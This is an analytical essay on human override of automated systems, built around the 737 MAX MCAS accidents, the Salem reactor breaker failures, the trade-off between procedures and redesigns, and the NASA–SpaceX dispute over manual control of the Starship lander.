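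To check the assumptions, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and made the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so there was no stick shaker or disagreement between the instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

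The simulator test was much easier than the accidents because the stabiliser was the only thing wrong. In the accidents, pilots first met symptoms that pointed to unreliable airspeed, which has its own checklist and memory items. The faulty reading that triggered MCAS also suggested several wrong causes to the crew, so the same fault defeated both the automation and the pilots who were meant to override it.

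Boeing expected pilots to treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot had trimmed. The revised checklist covers movement that is continuous or inappropriate for the flight conditions, which fits MCAS much better.

Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed that pilots would fully undo each push. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by independent experts whom the agency asked to check the redesign, contradicts that judgment. The board's pilots found that keeping control during repeated activations took considerable attention and constant use of the trim switches. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations if pilots did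 not counter them.

### Warnings inside Boeing

Some Boeing engineers had raised these problems years earlier. In November 2012 one of them emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a steep, tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the failure quickly enough.

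Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents on MCAS. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing found no record of sharing the documents. The committee acknowledged that the rules did not require Boeing to share the finding, but called its failure to do so inexcusable.

A trained test pilot had taken more than twice the assumed time to respond, which was a good reason to test more pilots. One slow response is weak evidence of how often pilots respond slowly, though, and the turn was more demanding than the normal flight for which Boeing had used the "major" rating. In the same documents, the milder rating depended on "pilot training to recognize the runaway". In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove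 MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

In December 2015, an engineer also asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another engineer asked what would happen if MCAS received faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that the pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the plane far out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue.

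Attendees at a meeting that month decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a bad sensor, and MCAS would be "small in comparison". The engineers had noticed that several alarms would go off together, but took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

### The wish to avoid simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Simulator time would have cost airlines money and made the aircraft harder to sell against Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

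This aim affected how Boeing presented MCAS. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, describing it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing managers also rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator to check the ordinary sensors against, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

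The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and too expensive to fit the MAX with a modern alerting system that helps crews decide which fault to deal with first. The House committee thought such a system might have reduced the crews' confusion. That is uncertain, but the system would have addressed the step at which the Lion Air crew failed.

It is harder to show that commercial pressure caused the flawed hazard assessment. Boeing used the same assumptions on aircraft with different training plans, and some engineers seem to have sincerely believed pilots would cope. But the pressure did make the assumptions less likely to hold, because pilots had no practice with MCAS and most did not know it existed.

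### How far crews and maintenance contributed

Poor maintenance caused the Lion Air sensor's false reading. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. Boeing's installation test would have revealed the error, but Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanic had performed the test properly. The photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

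Better maintenance might therefore have prevented the first crash, but relying on a single sensor would still have been unsafe. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its sensor failed. Boeing had good reason to expect a false reading eventually, because birds, jetways and other ground equipment had damaged these sensors on US aircraft at least 140 times since the early 1990s, according to a news analysis that the House committee cites.

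The crews' skill is more contested. The House committee notes that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air first officer had over 4,200, while the Ethiopian first officer had 207. But total hours are weak evidence that a pilot can handle a rare failure. The FAA's advisory board saw signs in the preliminary accident reports that neither crew adequately understood the trim system, and suggested that their airlines' training might be responsible.

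In 2022, American investigators commenting on Ethiopia's final report agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but also blamed the crew for using the electric trim inadequately and failing to manage the engines' thrust. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the resulting high speed made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The investigators also criticised the airline for not preparing its pilots to follow the instructions issued after the first crash.

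These criticisms are fair in describing what could have saved the aircraft. A crew that trimmed fully, reduced thrust and then used the cutout switches would probably have survived. But Boeing's safety case depended on almost every crew responding correctly, including the less experienced ones, at low altitude and with the stick shaker running. Even the crew that recovered had help from an extra pilot.

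### The directive after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed the signs of a false sensor reading. It instructed pilots to respond with the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. In a note, the FAA added that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the force on the column before moving the switches to cutout. The directive did not name MCAS. The FAA called it an interim measure, and Boeing began to rewrite the software.

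Unlike new software, a procedure could reach every airline within days, and the cutout switches worked. The main question was whether crews would use them correctly. Because the crew on the flight before the crash had landed safely, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and solve it with existing procedures.

One success is very weak evidence. By the 95% test used for clean records, it rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. The crew was also atypical because it had a third pilot. The next crew failed with the same aircraft and the same fault.

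In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a false activation. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give about 150 fatal crashes.

The FAA already had some evidence against the 1% figure. If crews failed only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one crash in the two known activations would have been about 2%. After the Ethiopian crash, crews had failed in two of three known activations, which would happen about once in 3,400 times at a 1% failure rate. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because it looked for activations only after a crash and may have missed some that crews handled easily. Still, nothing in the record supported a figure as low as 1%.

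In 2022 a National Academies committee that reviewed the FAA's risk method at Congress's request criticised how the method handled human performance and recommended a more systematic approach. Even the FAA's optimistic rate implied 15 crashes, so the case for letting the aircraft fly depended on how quickly Boeing could replace the software. The second crash came four months after the directive, before the new software was ready.

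### What the redesign repaired

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020. The agency's new goal for the stabiliser system was that, after any foreseeable failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The table lists the main changes.

| Change | Effect on the override |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° | One false reading no longer creates a demand |
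| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high | Pilots no longer have to keep countering new pushes |
| The software limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total | Pilots can hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Each flight computer checks the other's trim commands | A computer fault no longer demands a quick response |
| The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors works on every MAX | The fault shows itself more clearly |
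| Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures | Crews can more easily recognise the fault and choose an action |
| Pilots train on the ground and in a simulator | Crews practise recognising the fault and trimming by hand |
| Repairers check the sensor's calibration independently, and airlines tested both sensors before flying again | False readings become less likely |

The first change helps the most because it removes the need for pilots to override MCAS. The aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so if the sensors disagree, the software can switch it off without having to determine which sensor is right.

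Boeing intended the sensor alert to work on every MAX, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. It did not work on most aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them after learning this.

The check between flight computers came from a wider review, in which engineers stopped assuming that pilots would respond quickly. Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could also run the stabiliser nose-down and required timely action by the pilot. The earlier assumption had made this hazard acceptable. After simulator tests, Boeing reclassified such faults as catastrophic and added the check.

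The new runaway stabiliser checklist addresses both accidents. The steps pilots must perform from memory now include controlling the aircraft's speed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. These steps could have made it possible for the Ethiopian crew to turn the trim wheel by hand, but they also give pilots more to remember in an emergency.

In early 2019, an FAA board provisionally decided that a first version of the new software required only ground training. By September 2020, after further changes to the software, the FAA and regulators from Europe, Canada and Brazil wanted simulator training too. Pilots must now practise an MCAS activation near a stall, a runaway stabiliser that requires manual trim, and a false sensor reading on take-off.

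### What pilots still have to do

Pilots may still need the hand wheel after a different stabiliser failure. Boeing's data showed that turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force, even within the range of normal flight. The FAA has no numerical limit for this force, only a rule that controlling the aircraft must not require exceptional strength. Its advisory board could not test the wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator because it did not reproduce the force realistically. The board later accepted a Boeing report that compared the force with what pilots could apply to a mock-up, and test pilots checked the wheel in flight. Training now covers how both pilots can turn the wheel together.

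The board also considered the cutout switches, which on the previous 737 let pilots cut off the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. This option might have spared the Ethiopian crew from having to trim with the hand wheel. The board saw no purpose in restoring it, because pilots following the checklist use both switches anyway, and improvising with them could make matters worse. That argument is reasonable for the redesigned aircraft but would have been weaker for the original, since Boeing could have changed the checklist as well.

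A false sensor reading can still set off the stick shaker. Some foreign regulators wanted crews to be able to silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, so the FAA tested this in 42 simulator runs. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one run, the crew pulled the wrong breaker, which silenced the shaker but created new hazards that they did not detect. The FAA decided the procedure was riskier than the noise, but Europe and Canada allowed it.

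Four airline crews also flew realistic scenarios with the new software, and each crew faced at least four of seven failures. That is far too few crews to show that pilots will nearly always respond correctly. This uncertainty matters less than it did in 2018, because the aircraft should now remain controllable if pilots respond slowly.

In December 2020, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing officials had inappropriately coached test pilots before a simulator test of how quickly they reacted to a runaway stabiliser. The investigators concluded that Boeing and FAA officials had set out to confirm the pilot reaction time they had long assumed. Much of this came from whistleblowers, and the FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If Boeing did coach the pilots, their reaction times are not evidence of how an unprepared crew would react.

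### What has changed since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their aircraft. This includes details of any system that can operate important flight controls without a pilot's command. A manufacturer can therefore no longer keep a finding like the ten-second response internal.

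In 2019, the NTSB asked that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on all airliners certified in the United States. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to require systems that show crews which action to take first.

If Boeing had validated its assumed response times in 2012 the way GAMA recommended in 2023, and had used a false sensor reading, it would probably have seen how much harder the fault was to diagnose. But GAMA is an industry group and its recommendation is not binding, so a manufacturer short of time or money could skip this validation.

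The MAX still lacks the alerting system found on newer aircraft. The 2020 law set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without one, but in December 2022 Congress exempted the last two MAX models. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Airlines must fit these to their existing aircraft within three years of the certification of the MAX 10, the largest model.

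Some of the advisory board's requests were still open when the MAX returned to service. The board had asked Boeing to give higher priority to alerts that call for immediate action, and regulators worldwide to examine what skills they can reasonably expect of airline pilots.

Manufacturers also lack an accepted way to calculate how often crews will respond incorrectly. A joint FAA-industry study reported this gap in 2002, and the FAA still does not consider such calculations feasible.

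## How do designers choose between a procedure and a redesign?

Designers who find a fault in an automated system can write a procedure for handling it, or they can redesign the equipment to remove the hazard or the need for anyone to act. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA relied on a procedure while Boeing worked on a redesign.

### The usual order of preference

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five ways to deal with a hazard, from the most effective to the least:

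1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add protective features or devices.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For a factory press that can crush a hand, a designer could have a machine load the parts so that nobody reaches in. The next best options, in order, are to lower the force of the press, fit a light beam that stops the press when a hand breaks the beam, sound a buzzer, and tell workers to keep their hands clear.

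Under the standard, designers should avoid relying only on the fifth kind of measure if an accident could kill or permanently disable someone, put three people in hospital, or cost $1 million or more. They also cannot rate a hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings, however much they provide. But the order is a default, which designers apply within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

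Measures lower on the list rank lower mainly because they need more to go right during an emergency. Once a hazard has been removed, nothing has to respond to it. A protective device has to work, while a warning device has to work and a person then has to notice the warning, understand it and respond in time. If either device fails 1% of the times it is needed, and people mishandle 10% of the warnings they receive, the warning will fail to prevent harm about 11% of the time. A design change also stays in place when staff leave, whereas people forget their training and new staff have to be trained.

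There is little direct evidence for the ranking. A good test would compare accident rates across many similar hazards, some that designers had removed and others they had left to procedures. Case histories are much easier to find, but investigators mostly study the procedures that failed.

### The stuck breakers at Salem

Attempts to fix the breaker latches that stuck at the Salem reactor in 1983 had long relied on maintenance instructions. In December 1973, a breaker of the same type failed a test at the H. B. Robinson plant because of friction in the latch. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, advised plants to clean and lubricate the latch, at first every six months. It initially suggested a lubricant that could collect dirt, and corrected this about five weeks later. By February 1983, according to the NRC, single breakers had stuck at five plants, including twice at Salem.

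Salem did no preventive maintenance on the breakers, so nine years of written advice had not protected it.

The NRC also responded first with instructions after both breakers stuck and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. On the same day, it told plants with these breakers to test the latches within 24 hours unless they had done so in the previous five days. The plants also had to tell every operator about the failure and review the emergency procedure with each one as they arrived for a shift.

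The NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency required a redesign in July 1983. Reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox had to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well, the second coil that had opened the breakers when Salem's operators acted. Plants also had to test the two ways of opening the breakers separately, because a test that used both at once could hide a stuck latch.

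Both coils still opened the same breakers, so a breaker that jammed for another reason could defeat the automatic and manual shutdowns together. A 1984 NRC rule addressed this problem by requiring pressurised water reactors, the type at Salem, to have separate equipment that responds when a shutdown fails. This equipment automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine, which limits the pressure in the reactor while operators find another way to shut it down. The rule did not require Westinghouse reactors to add a second automatic system for dropping the control rods.

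Salem supports the ranking, because a wiring change removed a weakness that maintenance advice had not. Salem was also an easy case for a redesign, because the second coil was already in the breaker and operators had just shown that it worked.

### What favours a procedure

A procedure's greatest advantage is speed. The NRC could reach operators within a day of the Salem failure, but needed more than four months just to order the wiring change. Procedures are also cheap, and withdrawing a faulty one is easier than removing new valves from a hundred plants.

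A redesign can add parts that fail, such as a sensor that gives a false reading or software that acts at the wrong moment, as MCAS did. A procedure avoids that risk but can introduce human errors. One nuclear plant's instructions let operators stop all the emergency cooling pumps for up to ten minutes while they changed the water supply. Later analysis indicated that after a large pipe break, a pause of about two minutes could uncover the reactor core. The plant fixed the problem by rewriting the instructions.

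These advantages make a procedure most attractive as an interim measure, to protect people until a redesign is ready. Someone then has to decide whether it is safe to keep operating in the meantime. For a fleet of aircraft or a group of plants:

expected accidents while waiting = demands per year × years of waiting × probability that the crew fails

Suppose a crew somewhere in the fleet has to intervene once a year and the redesign takes two years. If crews fail 1 time in 100, the expected number of accidents before the redesign is ready is 0.02. If they fail 1 time in 10, it is 0.2. A regulator willing to accept 0.1 would let the fleet operate in the first case and ground it in the second, even though the equipment is the same.

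In this example, the choice between a procedure and a redesign depends on whether the probability that a crew fails is above or below 5%. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 60 trials without a failure to show that it is below 5%, and the fleet will have only about two real demands before the redesign arrives. Without simulator trials using unprepared crews, the regulator would have to guess.

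An interim measure can also reduce how often crews have to intervene. If extra inspections caught three-quarters of the faults before crews had to respond, the expected number of accidents would be 0.05, even with crews failing 1 time in 10.

Whether to redesign at all can depend on the same assumption about crews. Suppose the fleet will operate for another 18 years after the redesign is ready, and the redesign removes the original hazard but has faults of its own that will cause an accident about once in 200 years.

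| Expected accidents in those 18 years | Crews fail 1 time in 100 | Crews fail 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| With the procedure only | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| With the redesign | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Prevented by the redesign | 0.09 | 1.71 |

If each accident costs $500 million, including a value for the lives lost, the redesign saves $45 million in the first case and $855 million in the second. Whether a $100 million redesign looks worthwhile therefore depends on the estimate of human reliability, and a company that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to prefer the optimistic figure.

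### How interim measures become permanent

A stopgap procedure can easily stay in use, partly because a clean record is likely even if the procedure is poor. If the fleet needs the procedure once a year and crews fail 1 time in 10, there is a 59% chance of going five years without an accident, and by then the procedure will seem reliable.

Delay also makes the redesign look like worse value, because fewer years remain in which it could prevent accidents. If the company in the example waits nine more years, the benefit falls by half but the cost stays about the same, so postponing the redesign can give the company a reason to cancel it.

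An expiry date on the procedure can help. If the fleet has to stop operating after two years unless the redesign is in place, delay costs the owner money, and the owner has to justify any extension. But deadlines can be relaxed. Congress set one for modern alerting systems in new airliners, then exempted the last two 737 MAX models.

### Switching the emergency cooling water

US nuclear regulators compared a procedure with a redesign in unusual detail. If a pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor, emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. The water that escapes through the break collects in a sump at the bottom of the building, and the pumps must switch to the sump before the tank runs dry. They lose their supply if the switch comes too late, but the sump may not hold enough water if it comes too early.

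At some plants, operators make the whole switch by hand from the control room, and at others it is fully automatic. In a semiautomatic system, the equipment moves some of the valves and operators do the rest.

In 1981, after a review of false activations of emergency cooling systems, including four at the Davis-Besse plant in 1980, NRC staff asked whether manual, semiautomatic or fully automatic switching was safest. The NRC's *Issue 24* gave an early estimate that failed switching would cause 3.1 core melts per million reactor-years in manual systems, 1.6 in semiautomatic ones and 1.3 in fully automatic ones. The uncertainty was so large that the agency wanted a fuller study before it decided.

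Walsh, Brideau and colleagues (1996), in *Estimated Net Value and Uncertainty for Automating ECCS Switchover at PWRs*, found that plants' estimates of the probability that their operators would fail to make the switch ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.12. Some of this variation reflected real differences between plants. Haddam Neck, for example, had a tank about a third the usual size, which left its operators little time. But two analyses of the same plant, Oconee, also used very different figures.

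The team made its own step-by-step estimate for a plant with one manual and one semiautomatic reactor. It based the semiautomatic design on the one at Salem's second reactor, which the NRC had approved in 1989. In the plant's simulator, the analysts watched a crew complete the semiautomatic switch in 9 minutes, against a goal of 13. A supervisor read out each step, an operator carried it out, and a second operator watched.

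For the step that restarts two pumps, the analysts estimated a probability of 0.002 that the supervisor would skip its line in the procedure. They estimated a probability of 0.001 that the operator would choose the wrong control, and 0.15 that neither colleague would notice that error. The probability of failure was therefore 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.00215. Almost all of it came from the supervisor skipping the line, and that single slip could disable both pumps because one line covered them both.

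The analysts estimated that a crew would miss the low-tank alarm about 1.5 times in a million if it sounded alone, but 1,200 times in a million if five other alarms were already sounding.

The table lists the largest human contributions to core damage, per million reactor-years. The totals also include smaller causes, such as wrongly calibrated sensors.

| Failure | Manual | Semiautomatic |
|---|---|---|
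| Crew does not start the switching procedure | 13 | 13 |
| Crew does not restart the pumps | 12 | Does not arise |
| Crew does not open the sump valves, or arm them to open | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Crew does not close the pumps' minimum-flow valves | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| All failures to control the switch | 46 | 30 |

The semiautomatic system removed much of the work, but the crew still had to realise that it was time to switch, and failing to realise this was the largest human failure. Walsh and colleagues estimated that converting a manual plant would prevent 17 cases of core damage per million reactor-years. They also found a 22% chance that the conversion would increase the risk.

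Installing the semiautomatic system at all 36 manual reactors would have cost about $12 million, and operating it another $5 million. The benefits came to about $8 million, mostly from avoiding damage to the plants. The benefit to public health was worth only $0.9 million, and workers' radiation exposure from installing and maintaining the equipment offset $0.4 million of that. The expected loss was $9 million, or $4 million if the reactors ran for an extra 20 years.

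Walsh and colleagues also considered a new procedure under which operators would switch one set of pumps and valves at a time, so that one skipped line could not disable both sets. They estimated that this would prevent 25 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, at a cost of about $12,000 a plant. The expected gain was $9 million, or $16 million with the extra 20 years. The procedure was better than a redesign on both safety and cost, even though procedures are at the bottom of the usual ranking.

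The estimate for the new procedure was probably optimistic, because it assumed that the procedure would keep all of these errors from disabling both sets. A crew that makes a mistake with the first set may well repeat it with the second. If that happened half the time, the procedure would prevent only about 12 or 13 cases, fewer than the semiautomatic system, but it would still be far better value because it costs so little.

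Full automation might have prevented 43 cases per million reactor-years, because the crew would no longer have had to recognise when to switch. On rough and deliberately optimistic assumptions, it would have about broken even, or gained $13 million if the reactors ran for the extra 20 years. But Salem's owner had found that some of the necessary changes would allow a single component failure to disable the emergency cooling.

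The NRC closed the issue in October 1995 with no new requirements, almost 15 years after its staff had raised it. It concluded that semiautomatic switching was not worth the cost, whether or not plants ran for the extra 20 years, and this follows from the figures. The NRC does not explain in its summary why it left the cheaper procedure optional. The figures are also weaker evidence against full automation at plants that would run longer.

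All these benefits were calculated using human error rates taken largely from a handbook. The comparison is still useful because it shows what each measure would leave undone. Designers who choose by ranking alone could easily automate the simple steps and leave people with the hardest one.

### Can each remedy make the problem worse?

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to training, procedures and design. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that each can worsen the problem it is meant to solve, because designers treat people as unreliable machine parts and try to suppress the variation in how they work. People need that variation to deal with situations the designers did not imagine.

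People trained only for the normal job cannot cope when something else happens. Procedures describe work as their writers imagine it, so breaking the rules can be safer in an unusual situation. Designers also have to guess at working conditions. In a study of operating rooms that Hollnagel and Dekker cite, staff had to rearrange a new monitoring display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen.

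Automating a task changes what the remaining people do, though designers may assume that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. Olson (2001) notes in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to step in when they should have.

A system's design can also block human override. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot commanded a climb, and in that version of the aircraft they could not overpower it by pushing on the controls. They did not realize they had to disconnect it. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

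These examples show that any remedy can backfire, but not how often. A remedy that creates new problems can still be worth having. In the analysis by Walsh and colleagues, semiautomatic switching removed failures that caused an estimated 24 cases of core damage per million reactor-years and added new ones that caused about 7, a net reduction of about 17. Hollnagel and Dekker are right that the new failures matter, since a designer who ignored them would overstate the benefit by about 40%.

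Hollnagel and Dekker also overstate their case when they write that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined what was needed to save the 737 MAX. The crew on the flight before the first crash worked it out, with help from a third pilot. That crew's success supports Hollnagel and Dekker's view that human flexibility is valuable, but the next day's crash shows the danger of depending on it.

The best argument for redesign is that engineers can test equipment in ways they cannot test people. Houston's NRC memo, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, reports that after the Salem failures the plant's owner proposed testing each breaker's undervoltage coil every 31 days. Nobody could surprise the same operator with the same failure that often, because the operator would soon expect it. Engineers can also feed software thousands of different false sensor readings overnight and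 repeat the tests after every change.

This is a strong reason to prefer a redesign when people would have to respond quickly to something they rarely see. But testing reveals only the problems that someone thinks to include, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the false sensor reading. A redesign that still needs a person, such as semiautomatic switching, also has to work with that person. Olson therefore recommends developing design, procedures and training together. The Department of Defense requires programmes to check that every measure they choose works, which for a procedure would mean trying it with ordinary crews who don't know what is coming.

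## Should a rarely used manual control be kept at all?

Designers who doubt that people will use a manual control well can leave it out. This prevents accidents caused by misusing the control, but it also means that nobody can step in when the automation fails. NASA and SpaceX are arguing over this choice for a spacecraft that may soon land astronauts on the Moon.

### The dispute over the Starship lander

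NASA plans to return people to the Moon in 2028 under its Artemis programme and has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build the landers. It requires that crews be able to take manual control in every phase of flight. In March 2026 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether SpaceX's lander, an adapted version of its Starship rocket, meets this requirement. The inspector general described "a worsening trend" in the risk, in a passage quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*.

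The inspector general was worried partly about timing. According to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*, Starship's critical design review was due in August 2026, and changing a spacecraft after that review is slow and expensive. If NASA and SpaceX had not agreed by then, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make major changes late. The inspector general thought SpaceX would therefore be more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement. The two could then settle the matter because of the deadline, before anyone had compared the risks.

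The landing site is a strong reason to want a person who can step in. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, but the landers are supposed to tilt no more than 8 degrees after landing, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. Starship is 52 metres tall and could tip over. The engines may also throw up dust and rocks that interfere with the landing sensors. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that NASA has no way to rescue astronauts from the lunar surface, so a crew that survived a bad landing could still die.

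NASA agreed to review an earlier waiver for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule and look for lessons. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as unresolved. At the time of the audit, Blue Origin had not made its main decisions about manual control either. *NASA'S Human Landing System*, a later overview by the lander programme's manager, Creech, does not mention manual control and leaves open which lander will make the first landing.

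Published accounts of the audit explain NASA's concerns in more detail than SpaceX's position. They do not describe exactly which controls SpaceX is offering, so it is hard to judge from them how far apart the two sides are.

### What the Apollo landings show

The inspector general noted that astronauts used manual control in all six Apollo landings. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* states that they had to, which overstates the case because Apollo commanders planned to fly the last part of the descent themselves. On Apollo 11, the computer was steering the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders, and Neil Armstrong flew on to smoother ground. Nobody knows how many of the other landings would have succeeded automatically, because the commanders always took over before touchdown.

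Manual control on Apollo relied heavily on the computer. The commander tilted the lander to steer it and set its rate of descent, while the computer fired the thrusters and adjusted the engine. The Apollo record is therefore good evidence that a person can usefully choose where to land, but it gives much less support for a backup that would work without the computer.

Six successes are also too few to show that manual landing is reliable. By the 95% test used for other records without failures, they rule out only failure probabilities above 39%. The Apollo commanders had trained intensively to land by hand and expected to do it, whereas astronauts who expected to watch an automatic landing would have to notice a problem, understand it and take over, possibly within seconds.

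Modern landers can carry sensors that detect boulders and slopes, which Apollo's computer could not detect. But uncrewed landers still have trouble near the lunar south pole. Tribou points out in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that both landers sent by the company Intuitive Machines tipped over after touchdown. Those landers were much smaller and cheaper than Starship, so their failures are weak evidence about its chances, but they are a reason not to assume that automatic landing is a solved problem.

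### Why Crew Dragon's waiver may not transfer

Crew Dragon carries astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA waived its manual control requirement for the capsule, which has always docked with the station automatically, according to Tribou. Despite the waiver, the capsule kept some manual controls, and astronauts briefly flew it by hand on its first crewed flight in 2020.

The inspector general pointed out that SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people. Starship will have no such history before its first crewed landing. Even Dragon's cargo flights were only partly comparable, because astronauts caught the original cargo ship with a robotic arm when it flew close to the station, whereas the crewed ship docks.

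By March 2026 SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions for NASA, according to GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress. Twelve automatic dockings without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 22%. The cargo flights add to the evidence, but much of the case for trusting Dragon's automation must come from tests and analysis.

A failed docking is also easier to survive than a failed landing. A capsule can often stop, back away and try again, while a lander close to the ground is using up its propellant and cannot wait. Controllers on Earth could not take over the last few seconds either. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so their command would reach the lander at least 2.6 seconds after a problem appeared.

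SpaceX must land one Starship on the Moon without a crew before it lands one with astronauts. If the landing succeeds, it will rule out only failure probabilities above 95%. The test vehicle does not have to include the life support system, airlock or elevator, so it will weigh less than the one that carries astronauts. With nobody on board, the test cannot show whether a crew could take over.

NASA's Artemis III mission will test the Starship and Blue Moon landers with astronauts in Earth orbit in 2027, but neither test will include a landing. jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won't fly?* reports that the astronauts will not enter Starship after docking with it. NASA says the Blue Moon test vehicle will carry the major flight software and control systems planned for the crewed lander, so engineers can check some of them in space.

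### What manual control did for Starliner

The crew of Boeing's Starliner capsule used manual control in an emergency in June 2024, when several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The commander, Butch Wilmore, was flying by hand. He later said that the fourth failure left him unable to control the capsule's movement in at least one direction.

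Mission control asked Wilmore to take his hands off the controls so that engineers could reset the thrusters remotely. Enough thrusters recovered for the automatic system to take over again and dock Starliner. Manual control had helped keep the capsule in position until engineers could restore the thrusters.

Without Wilmore, the automatic system might also have held Starliner's position. His commands went to the same thrusters as the computer's, so a few more thruster failures could have disabled both manual and automatic control. At the Salem reactor, by contrast, the manual signal worked because it reached the breakers by a second route. NASA later brought Starliner home without its crew, and the capsule landed automatically.

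Still, the flight supports one of the main arguments for keeping a manual control, that a person may be able to handle failures engineers did not anticipate. According to GAO, a NASA investigation published in February 2026 found that too little thruster testing had left gaps in what engineers knew. They did not fully understand how the thrusters could fail, so they could not have programmed a response to every failure. But conditions for a human override were unusually good, because Wilmore was a former test pilot who had trained for this flight and was already at the controls.

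### How a manual control can do harm

A manual control gives people another way to make a mistake. In October 2014 the copilot of the experimental spaceplane SpaceShipTwo unlocked its movable tail too early during a powered climb. The force of the air swung the tail upwards and the spaceplane broke apart, killing him. Unlocking the tail was a normal step in the flight, not a correction of the automation, but an override control can be just as dangerous if it works when nobody should use it.

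Engineers can sometimes prevent this without removing the control. After the accident, they added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail at the wrong time. Such a device may also block a correct action in a situation its designers did not foresee. The pilots at Nagoya in 1994, for example, could not overpower their autopilot by pushing on the controls.

A lander crew may also have little practice. According to The Space Review, GAO warned in 2025 that Starship's delays could leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on its controls, which could make a fatal landing more likely. By May 2026, Blue Origin had installed a training model of its crew cabin at NASA's Johnson Space Center (*Blue Origin's lunar lander mockup is ready for NASA Artemis astronaut training*, 2026). Astronauts had tried early Starship cabin designs only at SpaceX's own sites.

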